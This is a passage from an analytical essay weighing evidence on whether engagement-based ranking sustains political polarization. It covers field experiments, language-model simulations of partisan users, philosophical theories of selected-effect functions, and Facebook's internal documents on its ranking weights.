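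*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of cause. The researchers recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them. Text counted as toxic if a machine-learning model predicted that at least three in ten readers would find it rude or disrespectful. About 7% of posts, comments and replies met that threshold. In the group with toxic text hidden, an index of engagement that included time, reactions and ad views fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, people in this group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (a 9% drop) and saw 27% fewer ads.

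So toxic posts did more than take clicks from other posts on the same site. But the treated users spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. Toxicity may therefore affect which company gets people's time more than how much time they spend online. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. People seemed to want more money to read hateful posts again, so they may have clicked more out of curiosity than enjoyment.

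The evidence that partisan hostility raises engagement is weaker than the evidence for toxic posts, which need not be political. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds on X, they found no significant effect on engagement. The preprint of their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), also reports an exploratory analysis in which political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Rathje and colleagues, unless hostility raises engagement more for the politicians and news outlets they studied than for other users.

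Hiding toxic posts also changed what people wrote. Users' own posts and comments, which the extension never hid, became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Toxic posts apparently lead readers to write more toxic posts themselves, so hostile content can spread even without retraining a ranker.

The rankers did not seem to adjust. People can't react to posts they don't see, so a ranker that learned from each user's reactions might have begun to choose fewer toxic posts for the treatment group. But one of the researchers writes in ProMarket that the posts it chose for them stayed as toxic as those it chose for the control group. This resembles the test of maintenance proposed earlier, because the extension removed some of the ranker's reward for toxicity. It removed very little, though, since participants could still react on their phones and a few hundred people barely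 affect a model trained on millions.

### Do polarized people use platforms more?

Using American survey data, Törnberg (2025) found in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* that more polarized people, as measured by the gap between their ratings of the two parties, post about politics more often on Facebook and Twitter. This link grew stronger between 2020 and 2024, but political posting declined overall on both platforms, as did the share of Americans using them.

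Törnberg describes casual users withdrawing while committed partisans keep posting. If hostility helps drive casual users away, polarization could reduce total engagement even as it makes the remaining posts more hostile. The surveys can't show whether polarization has this effect, because they only describe who uses which platforms. They do show why active partisans are poor evidence about a whole population's engagement, which also depends on the people who have stopped logging in.

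In *Affective polarization in the digital age*, Nordbrandt (2023) used surveys that followed the same Dutch people over time to see whether polarization affects social media use or the reverse. The results suggest that people's affective polarization influenced their later use of social media, but did not support the idea that using social media made people more polarized. For a loop to sustain itself, polarization must increase social media use, not just change it, and that use must in turn increase polarization.

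### Lowering polarization and watching engagement

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the link, because they reduced polarization and measured engagement in the same people. Their experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American election with 9,386 participants. A browser extension intercepted participants' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds on desktop computers. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking, and the researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of five new rankers.

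| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
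| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged interesting to both Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarization. Across all the rankers combined, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, roughly as much as it has typically grown in two and a half years. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or well-being.

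Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Four of the rankers broadly followed this pattern. The exception, Diverse Approval, had no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit and reduced time spent on X.

Engagement should have fallen on all three platforms if it depended heavily on polarization, but X's users were slightly less polarized and used it slightly more. This strengthens Hempel's complaint about alternatives, because a calmer feed seems to keep X's users engaged just as well. Facebook may face a trade-off between a calmer feed and engagement, since people used it less both in this experiment and when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts.

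However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of polarization on engagement, because the new rankers changed what people saw as well as how they felt. Someone might stay on X longer because the posts are more interesting, whatever they now think of the other party. The change in polarization was also tiny. Even if the effect were strong, with each standard deviation of polarization adding ten minutes a day on X, a fall of 0.027 standard deviations would cut a person's use by only 16 seconds. If more interesting posts added 35 seconds, the result would be the observed gain of 19 seconds, which would hide the effect of polarization.

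Comparing the rankers doesn't solve this problem. The two that significantly reduced polarization seem to have increased time on X, while Diverse Approval, whose effect on polarization wasn't significant, reduced time on X. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the maintenance claim were true, but the rankers' effects on polarization are too similar for the comparison to be strong evidence. The extension also couldn't measure phone use, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, which might eventually make them leave.

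A cleaner test would change people's attitudes without changing how their feeds are ranked. Stray and colleagues cite a review of attempts to reduce partisan hostility, mostly one-off interventions, which found an average shift of 5.4 points on the feeling thermometer. Researchers could give such an intervention to a random half of a group of users and see whether that half then clicked less. They would have to measure quickly, since the effects may not last. The result also might not apply to a whole population becoming less hostile, because people might behave differently if those around them had changed too.

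### What else could keep people divided?

Demand for toxic posts may exist independently of the ranker. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India that replaced the personalized feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with random posts. Over a month, these users saw 27% fewer toxic posts (which included attacks on India's Muslim minority) than a control group of 6 million, and spent 35% less time on the platform. But when they saw a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it. Those who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment reduced their time on the platform the most and reported spending more time on other apps.

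A survey afterwards found no difference in political attitudes, and Kalra concludes that users' existing tastes largely determine what they share. The fall in use is weak evidence about hostility in particular, because a random feed also removes the cricket, music or comedy a person likes. A month of random posts also doesn't show where the tastes came from, and years of personalized feeds may have helped form them.

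People's choices about whom to follow could also keep a network divided. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a persona based on a respondent to an American election survey. The users posted about the news, reposted one another's posts and decided whom to follow. By the end, about 92% of their ties were within their own party.

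The paper presents this as happening without recommendation algorithms, but half of each feed consisted of widely reposted posts from accounts the user didn't follow, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. A better test is the version that filled that half with the newest posts instead. In that version, attention was much less concentrated on a few users, but the network was just as divided.

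Larooij and Törnberg think reposting explains the division. When a user reposts something partisan, the user's followers discover and follow its author, and their feeds then contain more posts from that side. This loop doesn't require a ranking algorithm, and it fits Gauthier and colleagues' suggestion that followed accounts preserve the influence of X's algorithm after people switch it off. But the loop divides people only by whom they follow. The simulated users' personas were fixed, so the simulation can't show whether the network would make anyone dislike the other party more.

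A language model simulating a partisan may also produce a stereotype. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos investigated this in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), using the same simulation framework. A full persona might include the line "You are a strong Democrat" and lists of people and groups the user loved or hated. Before any interaction, simulated users with full personas reported a gap between the parties about 15 degrees wider than that of the real people they represented. Every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and simulated Republicans were just as harsh about Democrats.

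On the simulated platform, these users formed almost no ties across party lines. The researchers then deleted the lists and the party label but kept each persona's ideology and main political concerns. Cross-party ties rose towards the rates in real Twitter networks, although the platform hadn't changed. Deleting the same information only from users' public profiles had little effect.

Much of the division in the original simulation therefore probably came from the personas. Real partisans also tend to follow their own side, so reposting could still divide a real network, but the simulation is poor evidence of how strongly it would. Simulated users can sometimes predict how people respond. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), adding news to feeds changed simulated users' engagement in the same direction as in a comparable study of humans.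 Results about echo chambers may be less reliable. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) warns that they can vary between runs or with small changes in design. Larooij and Törnberg got similar results in all five of their main runs, so the personas are the more serious problem.

### Causes older than the feed

In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that American polarization has deeper causes than algorithms. After the Democrats embraced civil rights, the parties realigned, and party loyalty gradually came to overlap with race, religion and geography. Partisan radio and cable news then widened the divide before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2016, polarization grew most among older Americans, the group least likely to use social media. In one study of 12 wealthy countries over four decades, affective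 polarization fell in half of them, including during the years when social media spread. Williams also cites experiments with null results, such as one in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election and became no less polarized.

In another essay, *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, Williams (2025) suggests that social media mostly revealed and normalized views people already held but traditional media had excluded. On this account, the public looks more divided online partly because its existing divisions are easier to see.

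These are strong arguments against the claim that engagement ranking started American polarization or is its main cause. They are weaker against the claim that it sustains polarization, because what keeps a division going may differ from what started it. A retired person who never opens X may still watch television hosts and vote for politicians who have learned what does well there. Experiments on individual feeds would miss this influence. Stray and colleagues expect that changing a whole platform would reduce polarization more than their extension did, because the change would also reach people's phones, the other users they interact with and the creators who tailor their posts to the ranking.

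Williams concedes part of this point, noting that nobody can test what would happen if a whole society lost its platforms for a long time. But an effect that experiments can't detect may not exist. The international comparison also weakens the reply, because creators had reasons to write for engagement even in countries where polarization fell. A defender of the maintenance claim would have to say what else the loop needs. It might work only where two parties dominate politics, for example, but then engagement would be at most part of the explanation.

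### Which links hold

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Engagement ranking makes feeds more divisive | Good, from audits and experiments on X and Bluesky |
| Hostile posts make readers more polarized | Good, but the effects are small, and seven weeks of X's algorithm had no such effect |
| Hostile posts raise engagement | Good for toxic text, mixed for partisan hostility |
| A more polarized population engages more | Sparse and mixed |
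| The extra engagement keeps people polarized | No direct test |

The maintenance claim depends on the two weakest links. The evidence is better for a shorter loop, in which hostile posts attract reactions and lead readers to write more hostile posts. That loop could keep feeds hostile for years even if nobody's feelings about the other party changed. Hostile posting could therefore sustain itself even if the division between the parties had quite different causes.

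## Are the patterns selected effects?

Hostile posts may keep feeds hostile by provoking more hostile posts. But for that hostility to be a selected effect, there must also have been competing headlines, ranking algorithms, online groups or entire platforms that did not last.

### What selection requires

Larry Wright defines a thing's function as the effect that explains why it is there, but this definition is too broad. In the water cycle, clouds produce rain, rain fills rivers, and water evaporating from the rivers forms new clouds. Making rain therefore helps explain why there are clouds, yet it isn't their function, and a cloud that drifts away without raining hasn't malfunctioned. Godfrey-Smith (1993) observes in *Functions* that much of the later literature has refined Wright's idea.

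The philosopher Ruth Millikan added two requirements, which *Populations of Neurons and Rocks* (Roloff 2023) sets out in detail. One is copying. A photocopy is a copy because different marks on the original would have produced different marks on the photocopy. A child's left arm is not a copy of a parent's in this sense, because parents who had lost their arms would still have a child with two. The genes that build the child's arm, however, are copies. A reposted joke clearly meets this requirement.

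The other requirement is selection, because copying alone would give functions to too many things. Each year's orbit of the Earth counts as a copy of the last, since the Earth would be in a different place now if it had been in a different place a year ago, moving at a different speed. The same may be true of a divided public. People mostly keep their opinions and the accounts they follow, so this year's division carries over into next year, and a different division would have carried over instead. Polarization could persist like this for decades without having a function.

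In simplified form, Millikan's definition gives an item with a certain character, C, the function F if:

1. some of the item's ancestors did F;
2. C went together with F, partly because C causes F, across a set of things that included those ancestors and others without C;
3. this correlation helps to explain why the item exists.

For example, the genes for a certain heart structure spread because hearts with that structure pumped blood more often than hearts built differently. The second condition requires rivals that lack C, since without them there can be no correlation.

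Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* defends a narrower theory, on which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. That would exclude posts and rankers. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) applies her definition to words, customs and artifacts as well as organs, so we can try it on platforms.

Something that beats its rivals also has many traits that didn't help it win. The philosopher Elliott Sober therefore distinguished selection *of* a thing from selection *for* a property. Suppose a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls happen to be green. The sieve selects green balls, but it selects only for small size, since repainting the balls would not change which ones got through. A trait's functions are the effects it was selected for.

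### Divisive headlines in numbers

Suppose an online magazine uses four styles of headline. Insults attack the opposing political party, warnings soberly describe the harm it might do, puzzles hold back a surprising fact, and plain headlines state the news. Insults and warnings make readers slightly more hostile to the opposing party, while puzzles and plain headlines don't. Every headline gets the same number of views. Each month, the editors write 100 new headlines, imitating each style in proportion to the clicks it received the month before.

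| Style | Clicks per 100 views | Polarizes readers? | Headlines at the start | Headlines after two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 6 | Yes | 40 | 64 |
| Warning | 3 | Yes | 10 | 4 |
| Puzzle | 6 | No | 10 | 16 |
| Plain | 3 | No | 40 | 16 |

The number of polarizing headlines rises from 50 to 68, so there is selection of polarizing headlines. But insults and puzzles both become 60% more common, and warnings and plain headlines both become 60% less common. If we know how many clicks a style gets, knowing whether it polarizes readers doesn't help us predict how much it will spread. The insults spread because they draw clicks, and the polarization is a side effect. A researcher who compared only insults and plain headlines would miss this, because the polarizing style would always spread more.

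Now suppose that polarized readers click more on all political headlines. A reader made more hostile by one insult will also click more on the next one, whoever wrote it, and on sober warnings. An insult that polarizes its readers therefore does no better than an equally catchy one that doesn't, so these extra clicks don't make polarizing people part of what the insults are for. Polarization could affect which headlines survive only if the extra clicks went mainly to the headlines that caused it. Otherwise, its benefits could matter only in competition between larger units, such as magazines or platforms.

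### Survival without copying

Garson's version of the theory also covers things that last without copying themselves. One of his examples, which Roloff discusses, is an octopus with a neuron that responds to crabs. One of the neuron's connections triggers an attack and another triggers a retreat. After a crab hurts the octopus, its brain inhibits the attack connection. Garson holds that the other connection now has the function of causing retreat, because that effect explains why it outlasted the attack connection. In *How to be a function pluralist*, he also counts trial-and-error learning and the selection of antibodies as processes that can create functions.

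The difficulty is to define selected effects so that neurons have functions but rocks don't. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because their hardness slows the wear from waves. But biologists don't think a rock's hardness is there to resist erosion, or that a rock malfunctions when it crumbles. Garson first replied that scattered rocks are not a population, because none of them affects how long the others last. Neander then offered the counterexample of a pile of rocks that grind against one another in the waves. Garson answered that a rock in a pile affects only its neighbours, whereas members of a population affect many other members. His critics responded with the example of rocks in a tumbling machine, where they all collide with one another.

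In 2024, Garson accepted that he needed a better definition. He drew on a proposal by the philosopher Peter Schulte that the members of a population compete. Two mice running for the same food pellet are competing, but a mouse that falls off a ledge and injures another mouse is not. Garson concluded that the members must have something to compete over. He also allowed for cooperation, as when animals help one another reach a pool of water.

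He now defines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing by using a common resource in ways that help or hinder one another's use of it. Rocks in a tumbler don't use a common resource, so they are not a population.

Online, the common resource is often attention. A minute someone spends on one post can't be spent on another. Posts compete for these minutes through the ranker, which largely determines who hears us online, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

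### From posts to platforms

The table applies Garson's definition at five levels. Its last column gives the most plausible effect at each level, though some of these effects have not been demonstrated.

| Level | Rival variants | Common resource | What lasts | Effect that explains why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | Wordings and formats | Places in feeds, readers' time | Wordings that people repost or imitate | Drawing reactions |
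| Creators' styles | Habits of posting | Creators' working time, followers' attention | Habits that creators repeat | Drawing reactions |
| Rankers | Versions in an A/B test | Users' visits, the place of main ranker | The version that the company keeps | Raising the company's measure of success |
| Communities | Groups with different norms | Members' time | Groups that stay active | Holding members, perhaps through hostility to outsiders |
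| Platforms | Competing services | Users' time, advertisers' money | Services that survive | Hard to isolate |

Posts fit the theory best, because reposting copies them exactly and imitation copies them roughly. There is good evidence that toxic text raises engagement, so some hostile wording probably has the function of drawing reactions, which even Millikan's stricter theory allows.

One of Garson's examples of learning fits creators' styles well. An infant discovers that a piercing cry gets its father's attention better than a softer one, and makes a habit of it. A politician could learn to insult opponents in the same way, but only if the insults actually brought more attention. A habit that began with one lucky viral post would not meet Millikan's second condition. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa compare accidental histories to random drift in biology, which doesn't give rise to functions.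 Some hostile habits may have lasted through such accidents.

An A/B test compares a ranker with clearly defined alternatives, and the company decides in advance what counts as winning. The engineers' intentions matter less than that criterion. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa treat intentional design mainly as a source of variation, and use selection to explain which designs people keep using. If an engineer builds a ranker to calm people down and the company keeps it because it gets more clicks, its function is to get clicks.

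Polarization may not be a side effect, even if a company measures only engagement. A heart pumps by contracting, so its contraction is not a side effect, though its sound is. Similarly, if a ranker won its test because it made users more hostile and hostile users clicked more, polarization would be how it raised engagement. This could happen without anyone at the company knowing.

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that X's ranker did not raise engagement by increasing affective polarization in 2023, because switching it on raised engagement but left affective polarization unchanged. Users' political opinions did shift, and the experiment doesn't show whether that shift contributed to the rise in engagement.

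The case that homogenization is a selected effect is weaker still. If Netflix and Spotify kept the rankers that raised engagement in their experiments, they selected rankers that made consumption less concentrated or less uniform.

Online communities compete for members' time, and people who start a new group often borrow rules and habits from an old one. If hostility to outsiders kept members coming back, while friendlier groups lost theirs, hostility could have the function of holding a group together. This would supply the step missing from George Herbert Mead's remark about the solidarity of aggression. The evidence would have to be historical. Garson points out that biologists who proposed that zebra stripes deter flies gathered data on where the flies had lived in the past. Researchers studying communities could follow many groups from their founding, including those that failed, and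 check whether hostility itself helped the survivors or whether hostile groups had livelier topics.

Even then, the function would belong to each group's hostility, not to polarization. Polarization is a distance between camps, so a single group can't have it. Suppose ten left-wing groups and ten right-wing groups each become hostile because hostility keeps their members from leaving. This polarizes the platform, but the gap between the camps did not contribute to any group's survival.

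### One public without rivals

The main obstacle to treating platform-wide polarization as a selected effect is the lack of variation. Selection needs differences to act on, as Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa note, but a platform's users have only one overall level of polarization at any moment. There is no second, less polarized version of the same public competing with them for attention.

The public's states at different times are not rivals for attention, because they never exist together. If users were calm in spring and hostile by autumn, the hostility may have lasted because it held their attention, but it could not have taken that attention from the earlier calm. If the hostility returned because engineers had tried a calmer feed and then abandoned it, the rivals were the two feeds.

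A better reply is that platforms compete. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025) describes American social media platforms as competitors, although in "one of the most concentrated markets in the United States". They seem to compete for users' time. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, people spent less time on Facebook and more on other sites such as Reddit. So perhaps platforms with divided users survived because division held people's attention, while calmer platforms shrank or closed.

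A platform's survival is poor evidence about any one of its features, because there are few large platforms and each differs from the others in many ways. A platform that outlives its rivals might owe its survival to its owner, its video player or the year it started. Roloff raises a general version of this problem. When an individual simply persists, almost all of its properties persist with it, so selection seems to favour whole individuals. Reproduction makes it easier to single out a trait, because the trait can spread through a population in many different individuals. Roloff doesn't think this rules out functions for things that only persist.

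People also stay polarized when they switch platforms, so someone whom Facebook has made hostile to the other party is just as hostile on TikTok. If hostile people use social media more, TikTok benefits too, even if it did nothing to make them hostile. Rival platforms all get this benefit, as they do the extra clicks on political headlines, so it can't explain why one of them outlasted the rest.

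The reply could still work if polarized people stayed mainly with the platform that had polarized them. They might, because leaving would mean losing their followers and political allies. But researchers would have to show that this platform drew their time away from its competitors, not just that polarized people spend more time online.

### What would count as a malfunction?

A can opener that won't open cans (Millikan's example) still has its function, as does a heart in cardiac arrest, which is why we call them defective. If a platform's ranker has the function of polarizing people, a ranker that stopped polarizing them should also be defective.

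If a platform's users became warmer towards the other party over a year while clicks, viewing time and revenue stayed the same, the engineers would have nothing to repair. They would start looking for a fault if clicks collapsed while users stayed just as hostile.

The engineers' reactions are useful evidence because they suggest why the company keeps the ranker, but they don't make something a malfunction. Garson insists that functions depend on history, not on what anyone currently wants. A talk-show host whose audience depends on partisan anger might be sorry to see people calm down, even though nothing on the platform had malfunctioned.

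The test gives different results for different posts. An insulting headline has failed if nobody clicks on it, and has worked if many people click, even if none of them becomes more hostile. But suppose a propaganda unit tests messages, measures how much each one widens the gap between the parties, and reuses those that widen it most. These messages have the function of dividing people, so a popular one that divided nobody would have failed. The same sentence could have the function of attracting clicks or of dividing people, depending on why people kept using it.

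A feature can also remain after it loses its function. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call features vestigial, like the human appendix, when they are left over from a selection process that has ended. When YouTube switched from ranking by clicks to ranking by watch time, software useful only for predicting clicks could have stayed in the system for years. If it had then failed, that would not have been a malfunction, because nothing depended on it anymore.

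### Objections to Garson's theory

A single public is an obstacle partly because Garson requires a population whose members interact. Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, criticized earlier versions of that requirement as arbitrary. He borrows Sober's example of two plants at the edge of a desert that differ in how well they withstand drought. One can outlast the other through selection even if neither affects the other's water supply. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they need can also undergo selection if one divides faster.

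Bourrat therefore accepts the conclusion that Garson wants to avoid, that resisting erosion is a function of a rock's hardness, but he considers it an uninteresting one. He proposes that functions come in degrees, which researchers could measure by how much selection has adapted a trait to its environment.

Garson answers that without an interaction requirement, someone has to decide where a population ends. An ecologist might count the wolves of northern Idaho as one population, or all the wolves of North America. If functions depended on that choice, they would no longer be facts independent of what anyone thinks. He concedes that interaction also has vague boundaries, but thinks they are much less vague.

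If Bourrat is right, polarization could have a function even without competition between publics. If division lasted in countries where it held people's attention and faded where it didn't, holding attention would help explain where it survived, even though the countries' publics weren't competing for a shared resource. But the function would be weak, like the rock's, because things that persist without multiplying can only become fewer, and an improvement in one can't spread to the others. Headlines do multiply. Writers can copy a successful insult, alter it and then copy the best alteration, so hostile wording could become steadily better at drawing clicks. On Bourrat's scale, such wording would have much more of a function than a polarized public would.

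Roloff thinks too many effects already qualify as functions under Garson's theory. He argues that persistence can explain why an individual is still there but not how a trait spread, so functions based on persistence are marginal at best. Garson replies to such critics that requiring copying doesn't exclude every odd case either. In one imagined example, a machine duplicates any ball bearing that falls into a gap. Smooth bearings fall in more often and become the majority, yet few people would say their smoothness has a function.

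Roloff also doubts that interaction can mark out the right population. The octopus's two connections compete with each other, but their survival also depends on the octopus, which competes with other octopuses, so it is unclear why the other octopuses' neurons should not belong to the same population. Posts raise a similar problem, because they compete for attention with films and football matches as well as with each other.

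Garson requires that members be of the same type, but *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that this requirement is either arbitrary or too weak to exclude competition between species. Whether the patterns on platforms are selected effects could depend on whether X and cable news are the same type of thing. Classifying them as the same type would give X many more rivals without any change in its users or history.

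For learned connections in the brain, Roloff prefers Millikan's idea of a derived function. Evolution gave the brain a mechanism for strengthening connections that lead to successful behaviour, and the connections it strengthens inherit a function from it. This doesn't require a population of connections, so the idea also suits the retraining of a ranker, in which one set of parameters changes gradually without competing against others. If engineers keep a training procedure because it predicts reactions accurately, the resulting parameters have the derived function of predicting reactions. Even if the parameters also lead the ranker to divide people, they don't inherit that as a function.

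### A comparison with institutions

Hindriks and Guala (2019), in *The functions of institutions*, argue that institutions such as money, marriage and traffic rules exist and persist because they produce cooperative benefits. In one of their examples, Ann and Bob often meet at a crossroads. Without a traffic light, one of them could always give way, which would be unfair, or they could choose at random and sometimes crash. With a light, each does best to stop at red and go at green as long as the other does too. Both benefit from the rule, so they keep following it and it persists.

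Hindriks and Guala suggest that a church might exist officially for worship but persist because it promotes social cohesion, an example that recalls Merton's account of the Hopi rain ceremony. A critic could similarly claim that a platform exists officially to connect people but persists because it divides them. However, social cohesion plausibly benefits a church's members, while it is less obvious what cooperative benefit the public gets from being divided.

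Hindriks and Guala distinguish this kind of function, which explains why an institution persists, from a "teleological" function, the value it serves or ought to serve. Someone who complains that social media has failed as a place for public debate is judging it by a teleological function. The complaint could be justified even if every post and ranker did exactly what had kept it in use.

Larue (2025), in *Against Guala and Hindriks’ Functionalist Theory of Institutions*, objects that cooperative benefits are too general to explain which institutions survive. Driving on the left and on the right both prevent collisions, so that benefit can't explain why the British drive on the left and the Swedes on the right. Bad institutions also solve coordination problems, and if solving one were enough to make an institution persist, no institution that did so would die out.

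Guala and Hindriks (2020), in *Institutions and Functions*, define types of institution by the problems they solve, and treat particular institutions as different solutions to those problems. They could reply that they are explaining why there are traffic rules at all. Larue considers this reply but thinks it would make the theory uninteresting, because we want to know why we have these institutions and not others. This is close to Hempel's complaint about alternatives. To explain why a feed is hostile, we have to know how hostile posts performed against competing posts.

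Larue also objects that Hindriks and Guala offer a plausible story without historical evidence of a feedback loop. He grants that incentives could create such a loop, since each driver who keeps left gives others a reason to keep left. But we need historical evidence to tell whether a particular rule arose this way. He admits that this evidence is hard to get, because researchers would need to observe how the characteristics of competing institutions affected their survival.

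For rankers, companies can run that competition themselves. If they surveyed users' feelings about the parties during A/B tests, they could check whether the versions that divided people more tended to win. To find out whether the division itself had helped, they would need some rankers that hold attention without dividing people and others that do the reverse, like the puzzles and warnings in the headline example.

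## Purpose without selection

A platform's public has no rival publics to outlast, so polarization across a whole platform is probably not a selected effect. People who say polarization is "what the platform is for" may instead mean that the company wants people divided, that the platform reliably divides them, or that division now helps keep the platform going.

### What Facebook's managers knew

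Most of the public evidence about intention comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used such documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* to reconstruct the history of one change to the ranker.

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's main feed would encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. In the company's point system, a like was worth 1 point, a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers adjusted these points based on how the people knew each other.

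Zuckerberg said publicly that passive viewing was bad for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. According to the documents, the company was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. By August 2018, tests showed that time on the platform had dropped, but that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users.

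That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list, about things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth the same as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

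Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, but Facebook's data scientists agreed with him. They wrote that their approach had had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content". In April 2019, two researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team said its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook that they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but that "you use what works". Blaming Facebook was convenient for the parties, but their accounts still describe creators copying what succeeds.

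Staff also proposed remedies. The ranker raised a post's score when it predicted comments or shares from people further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

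The "angry" reaction has a similar history. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (2022) reports that Facebook's leaders at first resisted changing any weights, but eventually cut the value of an angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence. Engagement did not change, according to the blog post *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*.

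### Tolerating an effect and aiming at it

In early 2018, the rise in outrage could have had a purely functional explanation. The weights rewarded outrage, outrage brought comments, and the comments gave managers a reason to keep the weights, even if nobody had noticed the outrage. After the warnings, the same loop continued, but managers now kept the weights knowing about their effect. Elster would no longer call the explanation functional, because he required that the beneficiaries not recognize the effect.

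Once Zuckerberg knew about the outrage, he could have changed the weights and accepted fewer comments. To explain why the weights stayed in place after he knew, we need to know his reasons.

Zuckerberg's reasons also determine whether he was aiming at the outrage or tolerating it. Suppose a bar owner plays loud music to attract customers, knowing that it keeps the neighbours awake. She would accept free soundproofing. A landlord who played the same music to drive out a tenant would refuse it, because it would defeat his purpose. Zuckerberg's reported condition makes him resemble the bar owner, since he objected that the remedy might reduce engagement, not that it would calm the feed. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero was close to free soundproofing, and Facebook eventually did it.

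Leah Libresco Sargeant proposes a test like this in a comment that the blogger Scott Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*: whether a system would readily switch to producing the good without the bad if it could. Alexander likes the test but notes that an organization's members may answer it differently. A charity's board might gladly help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, but the chief executive would not. At Facebook, some staff were apparently willing to give up engagement for a calmer feed, but Zuckerberg was not willing to sacrifice much. His answer matters most for explaining the weights because he could block the change.

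Sargeant takes her test from the Catholic principle of double effect, which also rules out intending a bad effect as a means to a good one. This suggests a stronger accusation, that if managers kept the weights because angry people comment more, anger was their means of getting comments, even if they disliked it. Haugen came close to saying this when she told the British Parliament that "Anger and hate is the easiest way to grow on Facebook" (quoted in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*).

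Zuckerberg's worry about a trade-off doesn't prove that accusation. The credit for reshares presumably promoted recipes and baby photos as well as insults, so removing it could have reduced harmless engagement too. The documents also mostly concern outrage, toxicity and false content, and a manager could want angry comments without wanting Democrats and Republicans to like each other less.

Court cases in 2026 have added little on this point. In September, a New Mexico jury found that 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives were wilfully deceptive, Hendrix (2026) reports in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*. Some of the statements were about privacy, and others were about the company's policies on hate speech, violence and misinformation. In October, a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, according to the Associated Press article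 *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

The state's lawyer argued that Facebook profited from harmful content. But Schuettler (2026) notes in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* that the jury rejected some of the state's claims about removing such content, including COVID-19 misinformation. In any case, a finding of deception concerns what a company told the public, and a company might exaggerate its efforts against hate speech because it finds the hate speech embarrassing.

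Testimony in another trial that year, over harm to teenagers, is more relevant to motives. Arturo Béjar, a former employee of Meta, Facebook's parent company, testified that at almost every turn the company chose policies that increased usership and revenue over safety, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). If he is right, Meta gave safety a low priority, which is different from intending harm. His testimony was not about polarization.

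### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

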